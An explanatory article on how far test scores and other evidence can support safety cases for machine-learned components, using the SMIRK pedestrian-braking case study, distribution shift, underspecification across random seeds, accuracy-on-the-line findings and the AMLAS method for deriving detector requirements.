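# Machine-learned components in safety cases: what testing and other evidence can and cannot guarantee

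## Learned components, safety cases and the train-then-deploy process

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers produce by training it on data instead of writing rules. A common example is the camera software that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. It is nearly impossible to write rules describing what a person looks like from every angle and in any clothing, so engineers collect pictures with the people marked in them, and a training algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches the marks.

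Makers of machines that can hurt people often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that traditional safety work depends on knowing most of what matters for safety in advance. Learned components fit badly into that tradition. The practical question is when a safety argument may rely on one at all, and what evidence that requires.

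### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety in a given application and environment. The British standards body BSI gives almost the same definition in *safety case* (2023) but writes "acceptably safe". The word "acceptably" matters because no machine that moves near people is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable before anyone can judge whether the argument succeeds.

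The safety consultancy Adelard builds a safety case from claims, evidence and the arguments that join them. In an invented example, a driverless warehouse cart moves pallets at up to 1.5 metres per second through aisles where staff also walk, and it stops when a learned detector finds a person in its camera images. One claim might be that the cart stops before it touches anyone who steps into its aisle. The evidence could include measured braking distances and the detector's test results. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, including the difficult step of showing why the people in the test pictures can stand in for the people who will walk through the building.

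A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an open safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. One hazard is a missed pedestrian, which they rated very high in severity, though the driver can still brake. Another is "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated this as potentially fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

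The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately tiny: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead.

A safe state is a condition in which engineers consider the machine harmless. For the example robot, the safe state is standing still with the motors off. Stopping is not safe for every machine, because a car that stops abruptly on a country road may cause a crash, as in the ghost-braking hazard.

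An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. A grade might allow less than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. In *Safety Case*, the software vendor itemis gives the sample claim that a car meets the goal "avoid unintended braking" at ASIL D, the strictest automotive grade.

### Collect, split, train, score, release

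*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the development of a learned component into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. SMIRK's person detector went through all four stages, and Borg and colleagues published enough detail to follow it step by step.

They first required the detector to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to raise false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres. They then generated data in a driving simulator. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios, for a total of 4,928, and in another 100 a cone, sphere or other plain shape crossed the road. The simulator supplied the true position of each figure, which people usually have to mark by hand in real photographs.

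The developers then split the data into three sets. They trained and tuned on one, ran their own tests on another, and kept the third untouched for independent verification. Developers usually set aside a random share of the examples, but Borg and colleagues took a harder approach, giving each set different human figures because the images were otherwise too similar. The training set had a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual and a man in business dress. The verification set had a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

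For training, the team used a ready-made open-source design with about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the boxes the model draws with the true ones and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Ten passes through the training images were enough here. The team had set aside about a fifth of the development data, 27,843 images, for tuning, and used these images to choose the confidence threshold, 0.448, above which the detector reports a pedestrian.

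Engineers from a company that had not helped build the model then tested it on the 208,884 verification images. It found 99.9% of the pedestrians within 80 metres, but raised false alarms on 0.21% of images, double the limit. SMIRK therefore needed its second learned model, which rejects images unlike the training data. With that filter on, false alarms fell to 0.015%, but missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, a miss rate of about 3%, still within the limit of 7%. Someone who saw only that the system had passed would not know that the filter against false alarms had made missed pedestrians about eighteen times more frequent.

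Release means putting the model into the machine, and in a commercial product this is when customers get it. Borg and colleagues put theirs into a simulated car and ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. The car braked in every scenario but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started 20 metres away or less, so a correct detection can come too late to prevent a collision. They also warn that nobody should ever use their system, SMIRK, in a real vehicle. The basic train-then-deploy process ends at release, though Ashmore and colleagues count monitoring and updating as part of deployment.

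### Requirements in code and requirements in pictures

SMIRK is also useful because it has a conventional safety function next to the learned one. When the radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code calculates the time to collision from the distance and closing speed. If that time is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to the person detector.

An assessor can check that code in the traditional way. The requirement contains a specific number, four seconds, which also appears in the program. The assessor can check this number against braking distances, since a vehicle at 70 km/h travels about 78 metres in four seconds. Tests just above and just below four seconds will show whether the program meets the requirement.

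One requirement on the detector is that it must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. No line of the program corresponds to this requirement. What the model detects as a pedestrian depends on 7.5 million parameters, which were learned from pictures of three simulated figures. Even the threshold of 0.448 was tuned on data. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements" for the model.

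Part of the specification is a set of images, and gaps in a set of images are hard to see. The simulator's catalogue contained no girls and no female road workers. Borg and colleagues noticed and reported this, which they could do because the catalogue was short. With a few million frames from real streets, somebody has to think of the missing group before they can look for it. Written requirements have gaps too, but a reviewer can read one from start to finish in an afternoon and has a text from which to argue about what is missing.

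### What a held-out score guarantees

A held-out test checks a model on examples from the same source as the training data that the developers did not use in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the test as offering a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. "Distribution" here means the source and its mix of situations, such as the proportion of pictures taken at noon, in rain or with a child in them.

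The mathematics is short. Write *P* for that distribution, *f* for the model, *X* for a picture, *Y* for the right answer, and ℓ for a loss that equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The quantity of interest is the expected loss over *P*:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Engineers can't compute this directly, because *P* covers pictures that nobody has taken yet, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over *n* held-out examples. If the examples are independent draws from *P*, the average is close to the true value. Suppose the warehouse robot's detector misses the person in 200 of 10,000 held-out pictures that each contain one person. The measured miss rate is 2%, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points, and the true miss rate is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%.

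Testing provides a useful but narrow guarantee. It covers only the component's average performance on future data from the same source, provided nothing changes.

A test score is an average, so it can hide poor performance in rare cases. On SMIRK's verification images, the detector alone found 99.8% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but only 84% of those touching the edge of the picture as they entered or left the camera's view. These edge cases make up about half a percent of the verification set and barely affect the average, even though people stepping in from the side matter a great deal to a braking system.

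The arithmetic also requires independent examples, and frames from the same video are not independent. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from 1,888 simulated runs, at ten frames a second, with three human figures. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is much closer to the number of runs than to the number of images, and for questions about clothing or body shape it is closer to three.

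A random held-out test set has the same gaps as the collection it was drawn from. If the training pictures contain nobody in a wheelchair, neither do the test pictures, so the omission does not lower the score. The same training process can also return many models that score equally on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

### Distribution shift

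Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The right answer for any given picture has not changed, but the mix of pictures has. This is called covariate shift, in which *p(x)*, the distribution of inputs, changes while *p(y|x)*, the relation between input and correct answer, stays the same. The relation can change as well, for instance if a site decides that a driver seated in a forklift now counts as a person to stop for. Distribution shift often has ordinary causes, such as a loose camera mount, heavier rain than anyone planned for, or the use in Britain of a car designed for American roads.

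*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measures how much training only on daytime images affects pedestrian detection at night. It tests two detectors on the real night images in EuroCity Persons, a collection of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities. The score is roughly the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that range from very few false alarms to one per image. The detectors scored 20.0% and 19.0% when trained only on daytime streets, and 14.0% and 16.0% after further training on real night images. All four scores come from the same night scenes, so the difference is due to the training data rather than the difficulty of seeing in the dark.

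Datasets differ in more than lighting. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) reports that the leading pedestrian detectors of the time did well on the dataset they had been trained on and poorly on others, while a general-purpose object detector with no special tuning for pedestrians transferred much better. This is probably because years of competition on a few popular datasets had shaped the specialised designs to fit those datasets. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) shows newer detectors that transfer well to daylight city scenes but still do worse at night and in glare. It shows this only through a handful of example images, so we can't tell from them how often it happens.

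Cars on sale show a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-testing body, had given the Honda CR-V an "advanced" rating in its standard night-time test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes later IIHS tests with different clothes. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' outfits, neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed at all from 25 mph, at any of the lighting levels tested. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. These results show that a good result with one set of clothes may be a poor guide to performance with another. They do not prove distribution shift in a learned component, because IIHS does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed and does not say whether learned software was responsible.

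*AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* (*AASHTO Journal*) reports that in tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the systems' night-time impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. In the same tests, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from improving avoidance to making the system miss the pedestrian completely.

Even a carefully written operating domain does not ensure that a system meets only what its makers planned for. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign lies inside it, and the model may not have learned that sign if it appears in only a few training pictures. In the illustrative warehouse, the operating domain might be "staff on foot, lights on", and the training pictures might come from a summer when hardly anyone wore a reflective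 vest. If the site then makes vests compulsory, the robot is still inside its operating domain, but its detector is working on data that nobody trained or tested it on. The held-out score in the safety case does not reflect this change.

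## Why a good test score does not settle how a model behaves in use

In *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed*, a news story for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2020) reported on a paper about underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues, which a journal later published. He wrote that the process behind most machine-learning models "cannot tell which models will work in the real world". He quoted Alex D'Amour, who led the work: "We are asking more of machine-learning models than we are able to guarantee". When models fail in the real world, Heaven explained, people usually blame data shift, another name for distribution shift, but underspecification "could be an even bigger problem".

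ArnoldIT's *Smart Software* (2020), a blog post about the story, repeats one engineer's description of the paper as a "wrecking ball". Other headlines were just as dramatic, including Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* and Datanami's *Googlers Speak Out on the Scourge of ML Underspecification* (2020). In March 2021, D'Amour gave a talk under Heaven's headline, with an announcement that there was "no known cure".

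Heaven's sentence is fair if it means that a held-out test gives no basis for choosing between models with the same score. The headline is much broader. A held-out test does screen out bad models, and D'Amour and colleagues never claimed otherwise. They also didn't measure whether underspecification causes more failures than distribution shift, and they proposed several remedies, so "no known cure" is too pessimistic. Heaven was also wrong that all forty researchers worked at Google. *Facing Failure to Generalize*, a summary from deeplearning.ai, also lists MIT, Stanford, the US Department of Veterans Affairs and two Indian eye-care providers, among others.

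### Many models, one score

Write *F* for all the predictors that a model design can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. D'Amour and colleagues write *F\** for the predictors among them that the training process might return and that have nearly the lowest expected loss R(f) on the training distribution. With ε for a small tolerance, that is roughly

F\* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

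A training process is underspecified when *F\** contains many predictors. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently in use, because the process compares them only by their error on data from the training distribution. Its choice among them is then more or less arbitrary, and it may return one that does the job badly even if *F\** contains one that would do it properly.

The clearest example in the paper has no neural network in it. Epidemiologists often forecast an epidemic with three equations for the number of people who can still catch the disease (*S*), the number infected (*I*) and the number recovered (*R*), in a population of *N*:

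dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks almost everybody can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate only this difference from early case counts, because every pair of β and D values with the same difference fits them equally well.

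Suppose, as an invented example, that cases in a town of one million grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. An infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.8 gives that rate (0.8 − 1/2 = 0.3), and so does a period of 20 days with β = 0.35 (0.35 − 1/20 = 0.3). Under the equations, the largest share of people infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), where D is the infectious period in days. The epidemic therefore peaks at about 81,000 people infected with the shorter period and about 579,000 with the longer one. A hospital planner would want to know which peak to expect, but can't work that out from the early data.

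D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the model's own equations, so the model was exactly right and they only had to recover β and *D*. Their forecasts still had peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure, an arbitrary choice that had no effect on how well the model fit the case counts.

More case counts from the same weeks would not have helped. A held-out test would not have helped either, since both pairs of values also predict the held-out days equally well. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using information from outside the case counts, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and surveys of how often people meet.

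Neural networks are prone to the same problem because they often have more parameters than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network mathematically and showed that two copies with different random first layers have indistinguishable error on the training distribution. They could then find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one copy's error but barely affected the other's. Because they chose the shift to hurt that copy, the result shows that such weaknesses exist but gives little evidence of how often a machine would encounter one.

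Having many possible solutions is also part of why large networks work. In a discussion thread on Tildes, *the way we train ai is fundamentally flawed*, one reader called underspecification "a feature, not a bug" because, with so many parameters, the candidates very likely include a good solution. That seems right, but the developer still has to find out whether training produced that solution or another candidate.

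### Retraining with a new seed

A neural network usually starts training from random parameter values and goes through its examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Engineers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, so retraining with different seeds is a good way to see which aspects of the trained model depend on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing little besides the random seed. After confirming that the copies scored almost equally on the held-out test, they ran stress tests, each for one required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. They examined how much the copies' stress-test scores varied and whether the held-out score predicted them. They also checked that the differences were systematic and not just noise from a small test.

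Their main computer vision example uses ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pre-trained on a far bigger image collection. The BiT copies all started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in fine-tuning, the final stage of training. The stress tests used ImageNet pictures with artificial damage at the highest setting, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

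| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores were spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by about half a percentage point on ordinary pictures and about eleven points on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict scores on the damaged ones, since every correlation between the two was statistically compatible with zero.

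The spread on ObjectNet is much smaller, and BiT copies with higher ordinary scores tended to score higher on ObjectNet too (rank correlation 0.47). D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the copies differed more than they would if errors fell at random. The copies did not on ordinary ImageNet, but they did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and lower for BiT), so some were better than others at recognising objects in odd places.

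Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that two copies make the same mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Two versions of a person detector with the same miss rate would similarly miss different people.

But the table also counts against Heaven's suggestion that underspecification might be the bigger problem. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies from 75.9% to 19.7%, a fall of 56 points, while the choice of seed changed the result by only a few points. In these tests, most of the loss came from the change in the pictures and affected every copy.

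The experiment probably understates the problem in another way, because D'Amour and colleagues varied little besides the seed. Developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as how fast the parameters change during training and how many examples the algorithm processes at once. The researchers expect that varying these too would produce a far larger set of equally good models.

### Eyes, skin, kidneys and pronouns

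One medical example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Researchers fine-tuned 10 copies and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and sampling noise is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). For two of the copies, predicted probabilities matched observed disease rates equally well on the four familiar cameras, but clearly not equally well on the new one.

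The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more within some skin types than overall. Sampling noise could explain this for most of the groups. Only skin type IV stood out (p = 0.03), and one such result among four groups could easily be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

They also trained 15 copies of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They worried that the model might rely on when staff order blood tests, which depends on ward routines as well as on the patient's kidneys. To test this, they shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that play no direct part in the diagnosis. The copies got worse by different amounts. Two copies that differed only in their random seed also changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.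 In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information did just as well on the held-out test, so the developers could have removed the reliance on timing without lowering the score.

Language models with nearly identical test scores can also behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave the models sentences in which grammar alone determines the answer, and measured how closely each model's choices tracked the share of women in various professions. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the model's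 design.

Underspecification also affects much simpler models. The team used British genetic data to build 1,000 linear formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye. The formulas differed in which nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used, and they performed almost equally on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British", and a formula's rank on the British data was a poor guide to its rank on this second group (rank correlation 0.135).

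### How this differs from distribution shift

Underspecification and distribution shift are easy to confuse because both appear when the data change. D'Amour and Heller (2021) acknowledge in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that some failures have well-known causes, such as badly chosen training data or a training task that doesn't match the application. One example from the 2020 paper is a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, so the ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images. Any model with the best possible score had to use the ink, so every copy would fail in a clinic where nobody had yet marked the patient's skin.

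Retraining the model several times can distinguish the two problems. If all the copies fail in the same way, the likely cause is something they share, such as the data, the task or the design. If only some fail, the behaviour depends on random differences between training runs.

Suppose the illustrative warehouse robot works at a site that has just made reflective vests compulsory. Its developers train ten detectors with different seeds, and each misses 2% of people in the held-out pictures. If all ten miss about 30% of people in vests, the detectors did not learn from the training pictures what a person in a vest looks like, and choosing another seed will not help. If the miss rates for people in vests range from 3% to 30%, some of the detectors already handle vests well, and the developers can look for those. Adding vest pictures to the training and test data is sensible in either case.

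A system can do harm when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was tested on. In *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied Google's retinal screening system at clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to take the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Rejecting an image is better than giving a wrong diagnosis, but it left patients without the quick result the system was meant to provide.

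D'Amour and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such a system must work with the cameras and in the clinics where it will be used. The study isn't evidence of underspecification, though, because the clinics used only one system, and nobody knows whether a copy trained with another seed would have done better. A dark room is an ordinary case of distribution shift.

### Do held-out scores predict performance elsewhere?

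The strongest reply to this argument is *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on data from a different source. In most comparisons, the models that did better on the held-out data also did better on the other data, and the relationship was surprisingly regular.

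The relation is a straight line once both accuracies are on a stretched scale. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, they found

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

where *a* and *b* depend on the pair of datasets and hardly at all on the model. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. It explained 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years. Changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

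This is better than theory promises. The usual mathematical guarantee is only that

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where *D* and *D′* are the old and new data distributions and *d* measures the distance between them. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data could have anything from 65% to 100% on the new data. A bound this loose is little use in a safety case, and working out *d* would require knowing the new distribution in the first place.

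In most of the comparisons, models did worse on the new data, sometimes by a lot, and the line only makes that loss predictable. To predict it, developers also need labelled data from the new place to find *a* and *b*. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need those labels. It measures how often two models give the same answer, whether or not the answer is right. Where accuracy follows a line, this agreement does too, and developers can use it to estimate accuracy on the new data. For the illustrative warehouse, that would mean running several detectors on unlabelled pictures from a new site and counting how often they agree. The method depends on accuracy following a line, and a developer at a new site doesn't know whether it does.

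Miller and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues because Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were equally strong. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability very well across the whole population but is nearly useless for choosing between players who are all two metres tall.

The line's fit also gives an estimate of how much models with the same test score can still differ. If the line explains 99.6% of the variation, the remaining scatter is about √0.004, or 6%, of the overall spread between models. When that spread is about ten points, the scatter is about 0.6 of a point. So in the most favorable cases, underspecification barely affects average accuracy.

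Miller and colleagues found no such regularity in Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images used to train and test models that detect tumours. They tested the models on tissue from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the held-out test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

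The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Strong data augmentation (training on artificially altered copies of the pictures) narrowed the range considerably but did not eliminate it. Pre-training on ImageNet did not make the held-out score more predictive. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern. On camera-trap pictures of animals, the line explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch.

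Higher accuracy on test data can even go with lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the data, combined with features unrelated to the right answer, can be enough to cause this. They also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that these conditions can lead to a large error on new data. Real training data often contain some wrong labels because the people labelling them get tired and make mistakes.

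Nobody judging a machine knows in advance which kind of shift it will meet. New pictures collected in the same way as the old ones will probably be like the new version of ImageNet, while a new building with different lamps and a different camera seems more like a new hospital. Miller and colleagues give a good reason to prefer the detector with the clearly higher score, all else being equal, but their results don't justify skipping a test in the new building.

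### Larger pre-training and ensembles

One could also reply that the problem is temporary, and that models trained on enough varied data will learn the right behaviour. The table above partly supports this. BiT learned from far more pictures than ResNet-50 and was much more accurate on every stress test. On pixelated pictures, the spread between copies of BiT was also only a third as large as the spread between copies of ResNet-50.

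On pictures with altered contrast, however, BiT's spread was more than twice that of ResNet-50. This is surely partly because the ResNet-50 copies got almost everything wrong on those pictures, which left them little room to differ. But the BiT copies still varied many times more there than on ordinary pictures. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models improve, the behaviour that training leaves to chance may account for a larger share of the problems that remain.

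Pre-training can also cause variation. The BiT experiment couldn't detect this because all its copies came from one pre-trained model. The BERT experiment used five separately pre-trained models, and on the pronoun task, copies fine-tuned from the same one tended to resemble each other. A company that builds a detector on a downloaded model therefore starts with whatever tendencies that model got from its pre-training seed. Changing the seed for the company's fine-tuning will not reveal all of them.

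An ensemble averages the predictions of several trained models. This makes the result less dependent on any one seed, and ensembles are useful for noticing unfamiliar inputs because their members tend to disagree about them. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that if some members of *F\** behave badly in a new setting, the average will include their bad behaviour. For example, if seven of ten detectors overlook people in vests, their average probably will too. A carefully chosen single model may do better than an ensemble.

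All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and most date from 2020 and 2021. They show that models with equal scores can behave very differently, but not how large the differences are in a pre-trained vision model or a robot control model built in 2026. These newer models have learned from much more data, which could reduce the differences, but they also do more varied work, which gives them more ways to differ. The differences therefore have to be measured. A developer who can retrain the model can measure them directly, which takes little compute for a small detector. For a very large model, the budget may only allow repeating the fine-tuning, which misses the variation from pre-training.

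### Which model the evidence is about

Engineers measure a held-out score on one trained model, but when the training process is underspecified, any other model it might have produced would have scored almost the same. In a safety case, the score is therefore good evidence that the training process works on this kind of data, but poor evidence about how the model in the machine differs from the others the developers could have shipped.

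D'Amour and colleagues draw the same conclusion about stress tests, which they say support statements about "individual model checkpoints" (saved copies of a model's parameters) and not about designs or training methods. A published result for the same design is useful background, but the product contains a different checkpoint, which may fail a test the published one passed. The evidence therefore has to come from the exact file that goes into the product.

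Suppose the warehouse team tests ten detectors on 500 pictures of people in vests and reasonably wants to ship the best one. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard tried up to 10,000 random seeds on a standard image task and found that the variation was not very large, but that it was surprisingly easy to find a seed that did much better or worse than average.

But the detector with the best score will look better than it is. If all ten detectors really missed 5% of people in vests and made their mistakes independently, luck alone would typically spread their measured miss rates from about 3.5% to 6.5%. The team would pick the detector that measured 3.5% and think it was better than the others. To learn its true miss rate, they need to test it again on vest pictures that weren't used to choose it.

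The team might also want to claim that any detector its training process produces will handle vests. That claim requires tests on many detectors, and ten is too few. Even if all ten pass, the chance that the next one fails could be as high as 26%, because at that failure rate ten detectors in a row would still pass about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So unless the team trains and tests many more, a detector it retrains after release needs its own test results.

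## Stating what the learned component must do

A test result means little until someone has decided how well the component must perform. That depends on the machine and its surroundings, since the same detector may be good enough for a slow cart in a quiet building but far too unreliable for a car.

### From a hazard to a number

For the illustrative warehouse cart, the hazard is that it hits a person, and the operating domain is the aisles of one warehouse. Suppose the owner and the safety assessor accept at most one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. A hazardous encounter is a situation in which harm follows if the system fails to respond correctly, such as a person stepping in front of the moving cart without seeing it. The owner and assessor watch the aisles for some weeks and find an average of 0.2 hazardous encounters an hour.

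If *p* is the probability that the detector misses the person throughout such an encounter, then

0.2 × p ≤ 1/1,000,000

p ≤ 0.000005

The detector must therefore miss no more than five people per million encounters. These figures are invented, but the method is the usual one.

This calculation gives the detector the whole risk allowance. Brakes and cameras fail too, so the detector might get only half of it, which lowers the limit to 2.5 in a million. A separate safety device would raise the limit. If the detector had the whole allowance and a simple laser scanner stopped the cart in 99 of every 100 encounters that the detector missed, the detector could miss 500 in a million. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) allow a looser limit like this when another component provides redundancy. They also want developers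 to consider any human who is supposed to step in, including people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

The limit also depends on the building. At a busier site with two hazardous encounters an hour, the limit falls to 0.5 in a million, so a detector that was good enough at the first site may fail ten times as often as the limit allows at the second, even if it performs as before.

Reported error rates for person detectors are usually much higher than the cart's limit. George and colleagues' detectors, for instance, still had miss rates of 14% and 16% at night after the extra training. Even in SMIRK's ideal conditions, the detector missed pedestrians in 0.18% of images within 50 metres, or 3.2% with the filter switched on. Those two rates are 360 and 6,400 times the cart's limit.

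These are misses per picture, but the cart's limit is per encounter. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures in the time the cart has to react. If the detector missed 3% of pictures and each miss were independent of the others, it would miss all ten less than once in a trillion encounters and would meet the cart's limit.

But misses aren't independent. When SMIRK's detector misses a person in one frame, it is much more likely to miss the same person in the next. Borg and colleagues counted how often the detector, without the filter, missed a pedestrian in at least two of five consecutive frames. Its miss rate within 80 metres was 0.13%, so if misses were independent, this would happen in about 0.002% of sequences. It happened in 0.13% of them, roughly 75 times as often.

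For the cart, the most important figure is how often the detector fails to recognise a person at all. If that happens in one hazardous encounter in a thousand, perhaps because the person is kneeling to read a label, the miss rate is at least 200 times the limit of five in a million, however many pictures the camera takes. A test on a few thousand pictures also could not show that a detector meets that limit.

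### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, and at the end of each, the developers fill in a standard piece of argument that connects their claims to their evidence. They are expected to go back to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

In the first stage, developers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. They write these requirements without mentioning any machine-learning technique. In the second stage, they turn them into requirements that they can measure on a model.

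Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through both stages for a car that must recognise stop signs. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is likely to pass in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames, they also consider how many frames the car needs to respond safely, and how far away it must see the sign to stop without braking hard.

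They derive three requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. For the model, they combine these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score reflects how many objects the model finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit the objects. The model must reach the same score in rain, fog and glare, and when something hides up to half of the sign.

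The example puts the steps in the right order, but Paterson and colleagues don't give the numbers that connect missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames. This step is the hardest to justify because misses cluster. If 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it by detecting 19 signs in every frame and missing the twentieth sign completely. A car that drove through one stop sign in twenty would be extremely dangerous. Mean average precision is even less directly related to the hazard, and Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show that their chosen score satisfies the three requirements.

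When a machine takes over a judgement that people used to make, much of what people intend never gets written down. Hawkins and colleagues call this a "semantic gap". They also note that some errors do more harm than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less serious than misreading it as 70 mph, but both errors count equally in an accuracy score.

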